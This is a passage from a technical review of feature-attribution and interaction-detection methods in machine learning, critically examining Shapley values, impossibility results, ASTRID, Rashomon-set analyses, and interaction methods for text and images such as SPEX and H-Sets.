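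Shapley values aren't limited to single rows. Fumagalli and colleagues point out that v(S) can also be how much of the score's variance the attributes in S explain, or the classifier's performance using only those attributes. A method called SAGE uses the second definition to divide a classifier's performance among its attributes. SAGE's values depend on the true classes, so they avoid one of the weaknesses above, but they don't explain individual predictions.

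### What attributions cannot reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved a more general limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It applies to methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline score, and linear if the attributions for a sum of scores are the sums of the attributions for each score. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients, a common method for neural networks, have both properties. For a sufficiently flexible class of models, such methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves.

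A single attribute is enough to show why. Suppose patients' ages are spread evenly from 20 to 80, and two classifiers both give a 50-year-old a score of 0.6. Between the ages of 45 and 55, the first classifier's score rises by 0.01 per year and the second's falls by 0.01 per year. At all other ages, both give a score of 0.48. Both classifiers have an average score of 0.5, so a complete method has to give the patient's age an attribution of 0.1 for each.

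Suppose someone uses this 0.1 to guess whether the score rises with age, and answers "yes" with probability q. They will be right about the first classifier with probability q and about the second with probability 1 − q. These add up to 1 whatever q is, so averaged over the two classifiers, the guess is no better than a coin toss. Linearity extends the argument to many attributes, because adding the same function of the other attributes to both scores doesn't change the difference between them. Pair terms wouldn't help in the two-classifier example either, since each score depends on only one attribute.

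The theorem needs its condition on the models. In a linear model, the attribution is the slope multiplied by the distance from the average, so its sign shows the direction of the effect unless the patient is exactly average. But a neural network's behaviour can change near one patient with almost no change in its scores elsewhere. The theorem also describes only what can happen in the worst case, so it does not imply that attributions are usually uninformative for the models people train.

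The limit matters for algorithmic recourse, which means telling a person what to change to get a different decision. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend first defining the task precisely and then querying the model repeatedly. In the example, one could compute the patient's score at 49 and at 51 to see the direction of the change. This takes few queries for one attribute, but finding the effect of changing several attributes together requires trying the combinations, so interactions increase the number of direct queries needed too.

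### Replies to the impossibility result

No published reply seems to dispute the proof. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, accept that the usual requirements cause trouble and propose dropping most of them. They prove that as the model becomes more nearly linear, methods that meet these requirements all approach the same answer, the slope multiplied by the distance from the baseline. For more complicated models, they give up completeness and keep linearity. They define attributions for functions that are 1 inside a box and 0 outside it, and build other models from those.

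In their introductory example, giving up completeness leads to partial dependence. Applied to the two bits at (1, 0), partial dependence gives each attribute 0.5 for XOR and 0.75 for the additive rule, so it distinguishes two classifiers that Shapley values do not. But it also gives 0.5 for a classifier that ignores its inputs and always outputs 0.5, so it cannot distinguish that classifier from XOR.

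Others defend the use of imperfect methods. *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* accepts criticisms of SHAP and partial dependence as guidance for research but objects to "explainability perfectionism", the view that nobody should rely on such methods until researchers have fully defined what they measure. This objection is fair for exploratory work, where an analyst can check a surprising attribution in other ways, but less convincing when an applicant receives an attribution as advice and has no access to the model. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* argues that most of the reported limitations of SHAP come from existing tools and not necessarily from the theory. Flaws in the tools can't explain the result of Bilodeau and colleagues, however, because it holds for exactly computed values.

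Dataset-level rankings also face an impossibility result. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that no ranking of strongly correlated attributes can be faithful to each model, stable across equally good models, and complete, meaning that it orders every pair. If two attributes are nearly identical, one training run may rely on the first and another on the second, so a faithful ranking has to change between runs. The paper proposes averaging over many models, which would rank the two attributes about equally. The average represents the data more fairly, but it no longer describes the particular model that made a decision.

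### The approaches compared

| Approach | Question | Unit | Output | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | How much did each attribute move this prediction? | one row | a number per attribute | hides interactions in the numbers for single attributes |
| LIME | Which linear rule imitates the classifier near this row? | one row and altered copies of it | a coefficient per attribute | changes with the weight given to distant copies |
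| Shapley interaction indices | How much did attributes move this prediction together? | one row | a number per attribute and per pair | present larger interactions as pairs |
| Oh's taxonomy | How did the rest of the row change each attribute's effect? | one row | a label per attribute | changes with the threshold for a relevant effect |
| Average absolute pair terms | Which pairs affect the scores most? | all rows | a number per pair | hide rare interactions |
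| H-statistic | How much of a pair's joint effect is interaction? | all rows | a share per pair | highlights pairs that hardly matter |
| ASTRID | Which attributes must the classifier combine to stay accurate? | all rows, with retraining | a grouping | separates attributes when the loss is too small to detect |

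## Is a measured interaction a fact about the data or about the classifier?

Henelius and colleagues describe ASTRID differently in their two papers. In the workshop paper, they present it as a way to find out which interactions a classifier exploits, and in the longer paper, as a way to learn about the structure of the data. The experiments are almost the same. In the longer paper, they assume that a classifier that predicts well must use the interactions in the data. This assumption connects the two descriptions, because finding out which interactions the classifier uses would then also reveal which ones are in the data. Two small examples below show where this assumption fails.

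### What each procedure holds fixed

GoldenEye, ASTRID and Ojala and Garriga's Test 2 differ in the stage at which they shuffle.

| Procedure | Training rows | Rows to predict | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoldenEye | original | shuffled | how many predictions of one trained classifier change |
| ASTRID | shuffled | original | how well the algorithm predicts real rows after learning without the broken dependence |
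| Test 2 | shuffled | shuffled | how well the algorithm would do if the dependence did not exist |

GoldenEye can find interactions that exist only in the classifier. Suppose a dataset has several numerical columns of noise, and coin tosses decide the class. A nearest-neighbour classifier predicts the class of every training row correctly, because each row's nearest neighbour is itself. When GoldenEye is applied to these rows, moving whole rows within their classes changes no predictions, but shuffling the columns separately creates combinations that were not in the training data and changes about half of the predictions.

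GoldenEye would therefore correctly report that this classifier combines the columns. With ASTRID, the classifier would be right about half the time on new rows whether or not its training data had been shuffled. ASTRID would therefore normally put each column in its own group, which correctly describes the data.

Henelius and colleagues wrote that GoldenEye reveals even structure that comes from overlearning, whereas ASTRID reveals "only the structure really present in the data", as far as the classifier can model it. The claim is sound for groupings that fail the test, because a low p-value is evidence of dependence within classes regardless of the classifier.

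It is less sound for the groups that ASTRID returns. If nine attributes stay in one group, the search found no finer grouping that passed, but nobody has tested whether each of the nine depends on the others. The word "structure" can also mislead a reader who takes "interaction" to mean non-additivity.

### Dependence without non-additivity

Ojala and Garriga study two equally common classes in which two attributes follow a joint normal distribution. The means are (1, 0) in one class and (−1, 0) in the other. Both attributes have a variance of 1, and their correlation ρ is the same in both classes. Dividing the two densities gives

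log-odds = 2(x₁ − ρx₂) / (1 − ρ²).

There is no product of x₁ and x₂, so the attributes don't interact in the non-additive sense. But they are dependent within each class unless ρ is zero.

One can calculate the result each procedure would give at ρ = 0.8 with unlimited data. In each case, a rule predicts the class from the sign of a weighted sum of the attributes. Its accuracy is the probability that a normal variable with the sum's mean and standard deviation has the right sign.

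1. **Original data.** The best rule uses the sign of x₁ − 0.8x₂. In the first class, this has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1 + 0.64 − 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36, so its standard deviation is 0.6. The mean is 1/0.6 = 1.67 standard deviations above zero, which gives an accuracy of 95.2%.
2. **A rule learned from shuffled data.** After the shuffle, x₂ has the same distribution in both classes and is unrelated to x₁, so the best rule ignores it and uses the sign of x₁. The mean is now one standard deviation above zero, and the accuracy is 84.1%. It is the same on real and on shuffled test rows, because shuffling doesn't change the distribution of x₁ within a class.
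3. **The original rule on shuffled rows.** The variance of x₁ − 0.8x₂ rises to 1 + 0.64 = 1.64, because the two attributes no longer vary together. The mean is 0.78 standard deviations above zero, and the accuracy is 78.3%.

All three procedures report an interaction. ASTRID finds a loss of 11 percentage points, and in Test 2 the error more than triples, from 4.8% to 15.9%. GoldenEye counts changed predictions instead of errors, but a rule whose accuracy falls by 17 points must have changed at least 17% of its predictions.

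The second attribute is useful because it measures part of the error in the first. For example, x₁ might be a blood marker that rises with a disease and with dehydration, and x₂ a measure of dehydration. A doctor would subtract some of x₂ from x₁, and the amount doesn't depend on x₁. Reporting an interaction here is correct under the class-conditional definition, but it would be wrong to conclude that dehydration changes what the marker means.

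Ojala and Garriga's experiment illustrates this with a linear support vector machine, whose score is a weighted sum of the attributes and so can't contain a non-additive interaction. Test 2 still rejected independence when the correlation was above about 0.4. By the same calculation as above, the best accuracy at ρ = 0.4 is 86.2%, only 2.1 points more than without x₂, so it's unsurprising that the test did not detect weaker correlations.

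On the same data, naïve Bayes handles each attribute separately and gives x₂ no weight, because x₂ alone doesn't differ between the classes. Its accuracy is 84.1% with or without the shuffle, so ASTRID would put the attributes in separate groups, whereas it would group them together for the linear support vector machine. Both classifiers produce a weighted sum, but only the support vector machine fits its weights jointly. ASTRID's groupings therefore reflect how an algorithm learns, which one can't always tell from the finished rule.

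The measured interaction also depends on the data, even when the classifier is fixed. Suppose another hospital uses the rule x₁ − 0.8x₂, but its patients' attributes are independent within each class. The rule is right 78.3% of the time there, and shuffling within classes makes no difference because there is no dependence to break. The same rule therefore appears to use an interaction in one hospital but not in the other. On their poster about GoldenEye, Henelius and colleagues wrote that the groupings "represent the interaction between the classifier and the data", which describes them better than calling them a property of either.

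An analyst can test whether a loss of accuracy comes from non-additivity by restricting the classifier instead of shuffling the data. Sorokina and colleagues do this with their additive groves. They train one model freely and another that can't combine the two attributes non-additively, then compare their performance. In the example with normal distributions, the restricted model would also reach 95.2%. In the bank's XOR table, an additive score can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly, so the restricted model's accuracy could not exceed 75%, against 100% for the free one.

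### Dependence that costs nothing

ASTRID can miss a very strong dependence even with the best possible classifier, as in the example of the medical test entered in three columns. The same can happen with numerical attributes. Suppose two columns are near-copies of one noisy measurement, such as two readings taken a second apart. The measurement has a mean of 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a variance of 1. Within each class, the correlation between the columns is almost 1.

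The best accuracy on the original data is 84.1%, as with x₁ alone in the previous example. A classifier trained on the shuffled data learns to use the sign of x₁ + x₂. This sum is about 2x₁ in the real test rows, so it has the same sign as x₁. The accuracy is therefore still 84.1%, and ASTRID would split the columns.

This can happen even when the readings are not near-copies. When both attributes separate the classes equally well and have equal variances, x₁ + x₂ is the best rule whatever the correlation, so an algorithm learns the same rule from the shuffled data as from the original. The correlation can still greatly affect how accurate that rule is. At ρ = −0.8, the errors in the two attributes tend to cancel, and the sum has a mean of 2 and a variance of 2 − 1.6 = 0.4, which gives an accuracy of 99.9%.

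| Means in the first class | Correlation | Original data | ASTRID's shuffle | Test 2's shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.8 | 95.2% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| (1, 1) | almost 1 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 92.1% |
| (1, 1) | −0.8 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 92.1% |

Test 2 detects the dependence in the last row, because it compares the original rows with rows that are harder to classify. It misses the near-copies, as it did the copied medical test, because shuffling makes the rows easier to classify. (With independent attributes, the sum has a variance of 2, so its mean is 1.41 standard deviations above zero.)

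A grouping that passes ASTRID's test is therefore not necessarily the true factorisation of P(X | C). This matters for surrogate data because a classifier trained and tested on the surrogate rows would have a measured accuracy of 92.1% in both of the lower cases, while the true accuracy is 84.1% in one and 99.9% in the other.

### Would another good classifier show the same interactions?

Even if a classifier really combines two attributes, an equally accurate one may not. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same encounter. The three classifiers for the duplicated medical test are an extreme case, since they agree on every real patient but have different H-statistics.

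*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) proposes studying all the good models at once. An analyst chooses a reference model, a family of models and a tolerance ε. The Rashomon set contains every model in the family whose expected loss is at most ε higher than the reference model's. For each model in the set, the analyst divides the loss after scrambling an attribute by the loss before, so a value of 2 means that scrambling doubles the loss. The analyst then reports the range from the lowest to the highest of these values.

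Fisher and colleagues applied this method to COMPAS, a commercial program with a secret formula that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Nobody outside the company could scramble its inputs, but many models can predict its scores. If at least one good model relies on race as much as COMPAS does, the range of reliance across good models includes that of COMPAS. The researchers concluded that race, sex and possible stand-ins for them were probably not the main factors in the score.

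The same approach gives a range for interactions. Suppose two independent attributes are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the outcome contains the term 0.3·x₁x₂ along with some additive effects. A model that uses the coefficient b instead of 0.3, but is otherwise optimal, has a squared error (b − 0.3)² higher than the best model's. With the best model as the reference, the model with coefficient b is in the Rashomon set if b is within √ε of 0.3.

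| Tolerance ε | Lowest b | Highest b |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.52 |
| 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.62 |

At a tolerance ε of 0.05, every good model includes the interaction, but at 0.10 some omit it and a few reverse it. The change happens at 0.09, which is exactly how much leaving out the interaction increases the error (0.3²). All good models therefore share an interaction exactly when the best model without it is worse by more than ε. An analyst can check this by training a model restricted to exclude the interaction, as Sorokina and colleagues do, instead of exploring the whole set of good models. The analyst still has to justify the choice of ε, because the conclusion may depend on it.

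### Interaction scores across near-optimal models

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Cloud of Feature Interaction Scores in a Rashomon Set*, carried out this kind of analysis for interactions and presented it at the ICLR conference in 2024. (The first author is Sichao Li, not the Li who developed the permuted random forest.) Their feature interaction score for attributes i and j is

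FISᵢⱼ = φᵢⱼ − φᵢ − φⱼ,

where φᵢ is the increase in loss after randomly permuting attribute i, and φᵢⱼ is the increase after permuting both. It resembles iLOCO with the opposite sign, except that the model stays fixed.

Li and colleagues intend the score to measure non-additivity, but correlation also affects it, as it does iLOCO. Suppose the attributes in the earlier additive outcome x₁ − x₂ each have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.5. For a perfect model of that outcome, permuting either attribute alone raises the squared error by 2, and so does permuting both together, so the score is 2 − 2 − 2 = −2. A perfect model of the pure interaction x₁x₂ has the same score when the attributes are independent, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

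The measured interaction also depends on the loss. Li and colleagues illustrate their method with root mean squared error. For a perfect model of x₁ + x₂ with independent attributes, permuting one attribute raises this loss by √2 and permuting both raises it by 2. The score is 2 − 2√2 ≈ −0.83, even though the attributes neither interact nor correlate. With mean squared error, the score would be zero.

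This probably affects one of their results. They report that, in a logistic classifier for predicting reoffending, the interaction between prior offences and juvenile offences could vary about as much as the interaction between prior offences and the current charge. But a logistic classifier's log-odds are a weighted sum of its inputs, so the inputs don't interact on that scale unless somebody adds product terms. The scores could come from correlation, the scale of the output or the choice of loss.

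To find other good models, Li and colleagues start from one trained model and multiply its inputs by constants. They raise or lower the constant for one attribute step by step until the loss exceeds the tolerance, then continue with smaller steps. Every model they keep is the same network with rescaled inputs. They argue that any model in the Rashomon set has a counterpart of this kind with the same loss, but that counterpart may combine the attributes differently. For example, an additive model remains additive when its inputs are rescaled, so a search that starts from one would never find an equally good model that isn't additive.

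Their main real dataset has the records of 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida. With a neural network as the reference and a tolerance of 0.05, they compared their search with two other ways of generating models: perturbing the network's weights and retraining it from different random starting points. These are the lowest and highest scores for three pairs of attributes, in thousandths.

| Pair | Stretched inputs | Perturbed weights | New starting points |
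|---|---|---|---|
| age and race | −0.89 to 2.07 | −0.26 to 0.11 | −0.008 to 0.006 |
| age and prior offences | −1.22 to 1.98 | −0.17 to 0.14 | −0.010 to 0.012 |
| age and current charge | −2.57 to 2.68 | −0.30 to 0.35 | −0.012 to 0.016 |

Li and colleagues present the wider ranges as an advantage of their search and conclude that interactions can vary dramatically among models of similar accuracy. The evidence for these pairs is weaker than that conclusion suggests, because the largest score in the table is 0.0027, about a twentieth of the loss that the tolerance allows. All the ranges include zero, but the scores change sign mostly because they are so close to it.

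The last column is also the most relevant to whether a colleague using the same algorithm would find the same interactions. Retraining the network hardly changed the scores. For the five pairs with published figures, stretching the inputs gave ranges roughly 85 to 200 times as wide as retraining did. A determined search can find good models that nobody would get by ordinary training, which is a reason for caution about what the data prove, but it doesn't mean that results from ordinary training are unstable.

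In another experiment, Li and colleagues generated data from a formula with 40 attributes and known interactions. They trained a neural network on the data and ranked pairs of attributes by how strongly the network appeared to combine them. The ranking had an AUC of only 0.56, where 0.5 is chance, even though they describe the network's predictions as accurate. This supports their warning against inferring interactions from a single good model. The low AUC may partly reflect the ranking method, since a different method found all the interactions when they applied it to the formula itself.

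They then searched for near-optimal versions of this network and found that every pair they examined could exceed the threshold for an interaction. They take this as a sign that other models can make up for what the first one missed. But one of the four pairs they plot doesn't interact in the formula, so a wide range of scores doesn't separate real interactions from false ones.

Any such search finds at best part of the full range. Fisher and colleagues note that computing the exact range for neural networks is an open problem. Finding a good model without an interaction shows that the interaction isn't necessary, but a search that finds no such model may have missed one.

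### Follow-up work

Three of the same researchers have since worked on better searches. *Practical Attribution Guidance for Rashomon Sets* (2024) compares the importance of single attributes and attribute pairs across several search methods and tolerances, and its examples include credit data.

*Practical and Efficient Rashomon Set Sampling for Model Interpretability* (Li, Barnard and Deng, AISTATS 2026) presents a search method meant to work with any model and any loss, and to return a small set of models whose attributions differ as much as possible. On one artificial task and five real datasets, it covered a range of attributions at least comparable to that of TreeFARMS, an exhaustive method for decision trees, with up to about 100 times fewer models. Like the method in *Practical Attribution Guidance for Rashomon Sets*, it makes extreme attributions easier to find, but because it chooses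 models for their differences, the resulting set can't be used to estimate how common those differences are.

*CASHomon Sets* (2026) extends the search to several families of models at once, though it compares the importance of single attributes, not interactions. One of its results shows how much such comparisons depend on the definition of a good model. On one task, the same attributes were important for every model in its set, but not for every model in the TreeFARMS set. The best model made no errors, and the tolerance was a percentage of its error, so the tolerance was zero and the CASHomon set contained only one distinct model. The TreeFARMS set included models that predicted worse than a constant prediction. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether equally good models rely on the same attributes.

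### Classifier, algorithm or population

| Evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|
| A trained classifier's score is non-additive, or its predictions change when one shuffles its inputs | This classifier combines the attributes, on rows like these |
| Retraining on shuffled data does not detectably lower accuracy | This algorithm, with these settings and this many rows, does not need the broken dependence |
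| Retraining on shuffled data lowers accuracy significantly | The groups are dependent within classes in the population |
| The best model without a non-additive interaction is clearly worse | Models of this family need the interaction to predict this well |
| Some near-optimal models have the interaction and others do not | Accuracy alone does not settle whether the interaction is real |

An analyst may need evidence about the data or about the classifier, depending on the purpose. A hospital that wants to audit software it already uses needs evidence about that classifier, including anything it learned from noise. ASTRID is a poor fit for this because it trains new classifiers, and in the published experiments it trained them on only half the rows. A geneticist needs evidence about the population and has little interest in the quirks of one random forest.

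*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion about Shapley values. It argues that the choice between averaging over all rows and averaging over matching rows should depend on the application.

Anyone making a claim about a population also has to specify which population. Suppose a dataset pools equal numbers of patients from two hospitals, and the equipment at one of them adds 2 units to both of two measurements. Without this shift, the measurements are independent within each class, and each has a variance of 1. In the pooled data, the shift adds 1 to each variance and creates a covariance of 1, so the measurements have a correlation of 1/2 within each class. At either hospital alone, the correlation within each class is zero. The dependence is real in the pooled data, but recalibrating the equipment would remove it.

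Methods for using the Rashomon set to learn about the population also assume that some of the good models reflect the process that generated the data. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) describes this assumption as a hope. The three classifiers for the duplicated test show that accuracy can't confirm it.

None of this evidence is causal. Suppose two drugs are harmless, but doctors prescribe them together to all severely ill patients and no one else, and the records don't include severity. If 5% of mildly ill and 60% of severely ill patients have a certain reaction whether or not they take the drugs, the records will show a rate of 5% for patients who take neither drug or only one, and 60% for those who take both. Learning this interaction would make a classifier's predictions more accurate, and other accurate classifiers would learn it too, but taking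 patients off one of the drugs would not prevent any reactions. Fisher and colleagues derive a link between a model's reliance on a yes-or-no attribute and that attribute's causal effects, but using it requires knowing that no unrecorded factor, such as severity here, influences both the attribute and the outcome.

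## Can interactions be measured when there are thousands of inputs?

The 36 attributes of the chess dataset form 630 pairs. The thousand gene variants mentioned earlier form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. A set of m attributes has 2^m subsets, so each additional attribute doubles the number. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image classifiers, consists of 150,528 numbers, which form more than 11 billion pairs.

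ASTRID's roughly 79,000 training runs for 36 attributes would take 216 years at one day per run, which is fast for a large network. Methods for large networks therefore train the network once and only change its inputs, but they still can't test every pair. Najafi and colleagues, who measure interactions by second derivatives, concede that calculating all of them can be impossible, and suggest focusing on the parts of the input that most affect the model's output.

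For tables with many columns, Oh screens the attributes before testing pairs. He first measures how strongly each attribute interacts with all the others taken together, which requires one calculation per attribute. He then tests only the 66 pairs among the 12 attributes with the highest values. Unlike a screen based on main effects, this one can keep both attributes of an XOR, but it misses any pair with an attribute outside the top 12.

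### Inputs without a fixed meaning

Age means the same thing in every row of a table of patients, but the fifth word may be "good" in one film review and "the" in the next. Similarly, one pixel may show a dog's ear in one photograph and the sky in another. Averaging the interaction between the fourth and fifth words over many reviews would mix thousands of unrelated word pairs, and shuffling the fifth words among the positive reviews would mostly produce broken sentences.

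Gene variants don't have this problem, because each column represents the same position in everyone's DNA. For text, an analyst could make one column for each word in the vocabulary, recording whether a review contains it. That gives the columns a stable meaning but discards word order. A vocabulary of 20,000 words also still has about 200 million pairs.

Most methods for text and images therefore look for interactions within a single example, such as one review. The fifth word of that review is fixed, and the analyst can hide it or leave it visible.

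### Interactions among hidden words

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Hiding "never" turns a positive rating into a negative one. Suppose a model gives these invented scores when a neutral placeholder replaces the hidden words.

| Visible words | Score |
|---|---|
| "never" and "fails" | +1 |
| only "fails" | −1 |
| only "never" | −1 |
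| neither | +1 |

Let f(S) be the score when the words in the set S are visible. For every set of words T, the Fourier transform gives a coefficient

F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) Σ (−1)^|S∩T| f(S),

where n is the number of words, the sum runs over all 2ⁿ sets S, and |S∩T| is the number of words that S and T share. The coefficient is (1 − 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = 0 for each word alone and (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1 for the pair. One number therefore describes all four scores. This is the functional ANOVA decomposition again, with every word visible in half of the cases, independently of the others.

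A review of 400 words has 2⁴⁰⁰ coefficients, far too many to calculate. SPEX assumes that only a few of them are large, a property called sparsity.

### How SPEX chooses what to hide

SPEX finds the large coefficients without testing each set of words:

1. **Sort the interactions into sums.** SPEX draws eight random sets of words and combines them in every possible way, which gives 256 masks, or patterns of hidden words. From the model's 256 scores it calculates 256 sums of coefficients. Each possible interaction contributes to one sum, depending on whether it shares an odd or even number of words with each of the eight sets. If few interactions are large, many sums will contain only one large one.
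2. **Identify the words.** SPEX repeats the queries after flipping some words, so that hidden ones become visible and visible ones hidden. An interaction changes sign if the flip affects an odd number of its words. The coefficient for "never" and "fails" changes sign if the flip affects exactly one of them. The pattern of signs over many flips reveals which words are involved.
3. **Subtract and repeat.** SPEX subtracts each interaction it has found from the other sums that contain it. This may leave another large interaction alone in its sum.

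The model's other interactions add noise, so some signs will be wrong. SPEX therefore chooses the flips with an error-correcting code, a technique from digital communication for recovering a message from a noisy signal. The basic version works only if the number of words in the interaction plus the number of wrong signs is at most five.

For a review of 216 to 466 words, SPEX uses three independent collections of 256 masks. It queries the model with each mask once unflipped and once with each of 45 flips, for a total of 3 × 256 × 46 = 35,328 queries. A text of 1,000 words needs 43,008 queries, even though it has more than 8 trillion sets of five words. The number of queries grows slowly with the length of the text, but it is high even for short texts.

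### How well the interactions predict the model

Kang and colleagues test whether the coefficients SPEX finds can predict the model's score under 10,000 new random masks. Their measure, faithfulness, is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average score. It differs from GoldenEye's fidelity, which counts unchanged labels. The test data are film reviews and two sets of questions about texts, DROP and HotpotQA. The last column gives results for an index that fits every pair, which was too slow for longer inputs.

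| Input | SPEX | LIME | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Reviews, 256–511 words | 0.76 | 0.62 | – |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | – |
| DROP, 256–511 words | 0.48 | 0.43 | – |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | – |

SPEX was more faithful than LIME, which scores words one at a time, in all six rows. For reviews of 256 to 511 words, SPEX used about 100 coefficients on average. But on the same reviews, LIME's sum of single-word effects explained 0.62 of the variation, which is most of what SPEX explained. The interactions added 0.14, and about a quarter of the variation remained unexplained.

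These figures describe the model's behaviour on texts with about half the words missing. If each of 400 words is visible with probability one half, a mask leaves 200 words visible on average, with a standard deviation of 10. Practically none of the 10,000 test masks will leave more than 250 visible, so high faithfulness is weak evidence of how the model treats the full review that a user wants explained.

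In a second test, Kang and colleagues stayed closer to the original text by hiding only the few words that each method ranked as most influential, then measured how much the score changed. For long inputs, hiding the words chosen by SPEX changed the score more than hiding those chosen by methods that ignore interactions.

They also gave two language models a variant of the trolley problem in which the trolley is moving away from the people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini answered incorrectly 92.1% of the time. SPEX found that the two occurrences of "trolley" combined with "pulling" and "lever" to push the model towards the wrong answer, perhaps because it had learned the original puzzle too well. A small Llama model was right only 11.8% of the time. The last sentence of the puzzle warns that pulling the lever could cause a strain, and SPEX gave many words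 in that sentence a negative effect. Deleting the sentence raised the accuracy to 20.8%. This supports SPEX's explanation, although it mainly tests the effects that SPEX assigned to single words.

### Nested interactions

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of queries by also assuming that large interactions are nested. Under this assumption, if three words interact strongly, pairs of those words and the single words will usually have large coefficients too.

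To check this, they took the k largest coefficients, dropped one word at a time from each coefficient's set of words, and counted how often the smaller set's coefficient was also among the k largest. On samples of reviews and captioned images, the average was above 80%. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a single word always passes if the constant term is on the list. Suppose the list contains the constant, {1}, {2} and {1, 3}. The first three entries count as fully nested and the last as half nested, so the average is 7/8, even though the list has only one pair and {3}, one of its two subsets, is missing.

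The assumption is plausible if models combine words mostly as "and" conditions. The earlier alarm, which goes off only if all four conditions hold, has 16 Fourier coefficients of equal size, one for every subset of the conditions. A score that depends on whether the number of visible words is odd or even has only one nonzero coefficient, which belongs to the full set of words and not to any smaller subset.

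ProxySPEX hides random words and records the model's scores. It then trains boosted trees to predict the score from which words are visible. Boosted trees are a series of small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the previous ones. The trees' coefficients can be calculated exactly, and about 200 coefficients were enough to retain the trees' faithfulness. For an input with 100 parts, Butler and colleagues used between about 1,300 and 5,300 queries, compared with 31,488 for SPEX at its usual setting.

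In the reported experiments, ProxySPEX needed about a tenth of SPEX's queries to be equally faithful, and it was roughly 15% to 25% more faithful than a sum of single effects. It was only about three times faster than SPEX for reviews and five times faster for captioned images, partly because fitting the trees takes time.

The method does not work well when the interactions are not nested. In a simulation with ten random five-way interactions and no smaller ones, the boosted trees performed poorly because no single word looked useful at the first split, as in the bank example. An analyst can detect this failure by checking the trees' predictions on new masks.

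All the results for text and captioned images explain one input at a time, so they don't show whether a model combines "never" and "fails" the same way in other reviews.

### From pairs of pixels to sets

*H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues, 2026) searches for interactions among the pixels of one image. The method first divides the image into regions with Segment Anything, a program that finds the outlines of objects, and uses Integrated Gradients to find an important pixel in a region. It then calculates the mixed second derivatives of the class score with respect to this pixel and each other pixel. Pixels whose second derivative exceeds a threshold join the first pixel's set. The search continues from the newly added pixels while the set is below its size limit, which is 2,000 pixels in most of the experiments. The method usually builds five sets per image.

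Mehrotra and colleagues justify this with Sorokina and colleagues' result that every subset of a larger interaction also interacts. But attributes can interact in pairs without all interacting at once. A set of 2,000 pixels contains almost two million pairs, and the search can complete the set after testing only the 1,999 pairs that include the starting pixel. The search also ignores negative second derivatives, so it can miss pixels that weaken each other's effect.

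The method then scores each set of pixels by how strongly the classifier responds when they change together. The formula adds up the responses for random subsets. Mehrotra and colleagues describe the score as a Harsanyi dividend, but the formula does not subtract the effects of smaller subsets, as a Harsanyi dividend would. A set would therefore get a positive score even if the classifier were purely additive, so the score does not isolate the interaction.

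Archipelago (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) narrows the search by treating patches of neighbouring pixels as the attributes. Mehrotra and colleagues compared the methods on 1,000 correctly classified images each from ImageNet and a set of bird photographs. They replaced the pixels each method ranked highest and measured how quickly the classifier's accuracy fell. Higher numbers mean a faster fall.

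| Images and network | H-Sets | Archipelago | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, VGG | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| ImageNet, ResNet | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| ImageNet, MobileNet | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Birds, VGG | 0.65 | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Birds, ResNet | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Birds, DenseNet | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Birds, MobileNet | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.56 |

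H-Sets did better than Archipelago in every row, but took 16 to 46 seconds per image compared with 6 to 14. Integrated Gradients ignores interactions and takes less than a third of a second. On the bird images, it came within 0.05 of H-Sets and beat Archipelago every time.

The improvement may come more from the choice of starting pixels than from the interactions. When Mehrotra and colleagues started from random pixels, H-Sets scored lower than Integrated Gradients alone on the birds for three of the four networks. When they raised the threshold for an interaction from 0.1 to 0.8 in a test with one network, the results hardly changed. They interpret this as robustness, but it could also mean that the score barely depends on which pixels interact. The comparison rates importance maps for single images and doesn't test whether either method recovers known interactions.

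### Concepts that people can name

Describing each image by concepts, such as whether a face has makeup or long hair, is one way to make statements about a whole dataset again. Concepts have the same meaning in every image, and there are few of them, so there are also few pairs (45 for ten concepts).

*Bayesian Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA model* (2025) fits a model with single and joint terms to five such concepts. In one portrait of a woman, the term for makeup alone pointed towards "male", but its joint terms with long hair and with an angular face pointed towards "female", which the model correctly predicted. These contributions are specific to that portrait, though the model calculates them with the same functions for every image.

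The paper also compares the five-concept model with a linear model that has ten concepts and no interactions, and concludes that interactions improve predictions more than additional concepts do. The comparison is not entirely fair, because GPT-5 supplied the five additional concepts and the paper acknowledges that their quality may be a problem. The interactions also describe the model that combines the concepts, and a network trained directly on the pixels may work differently.

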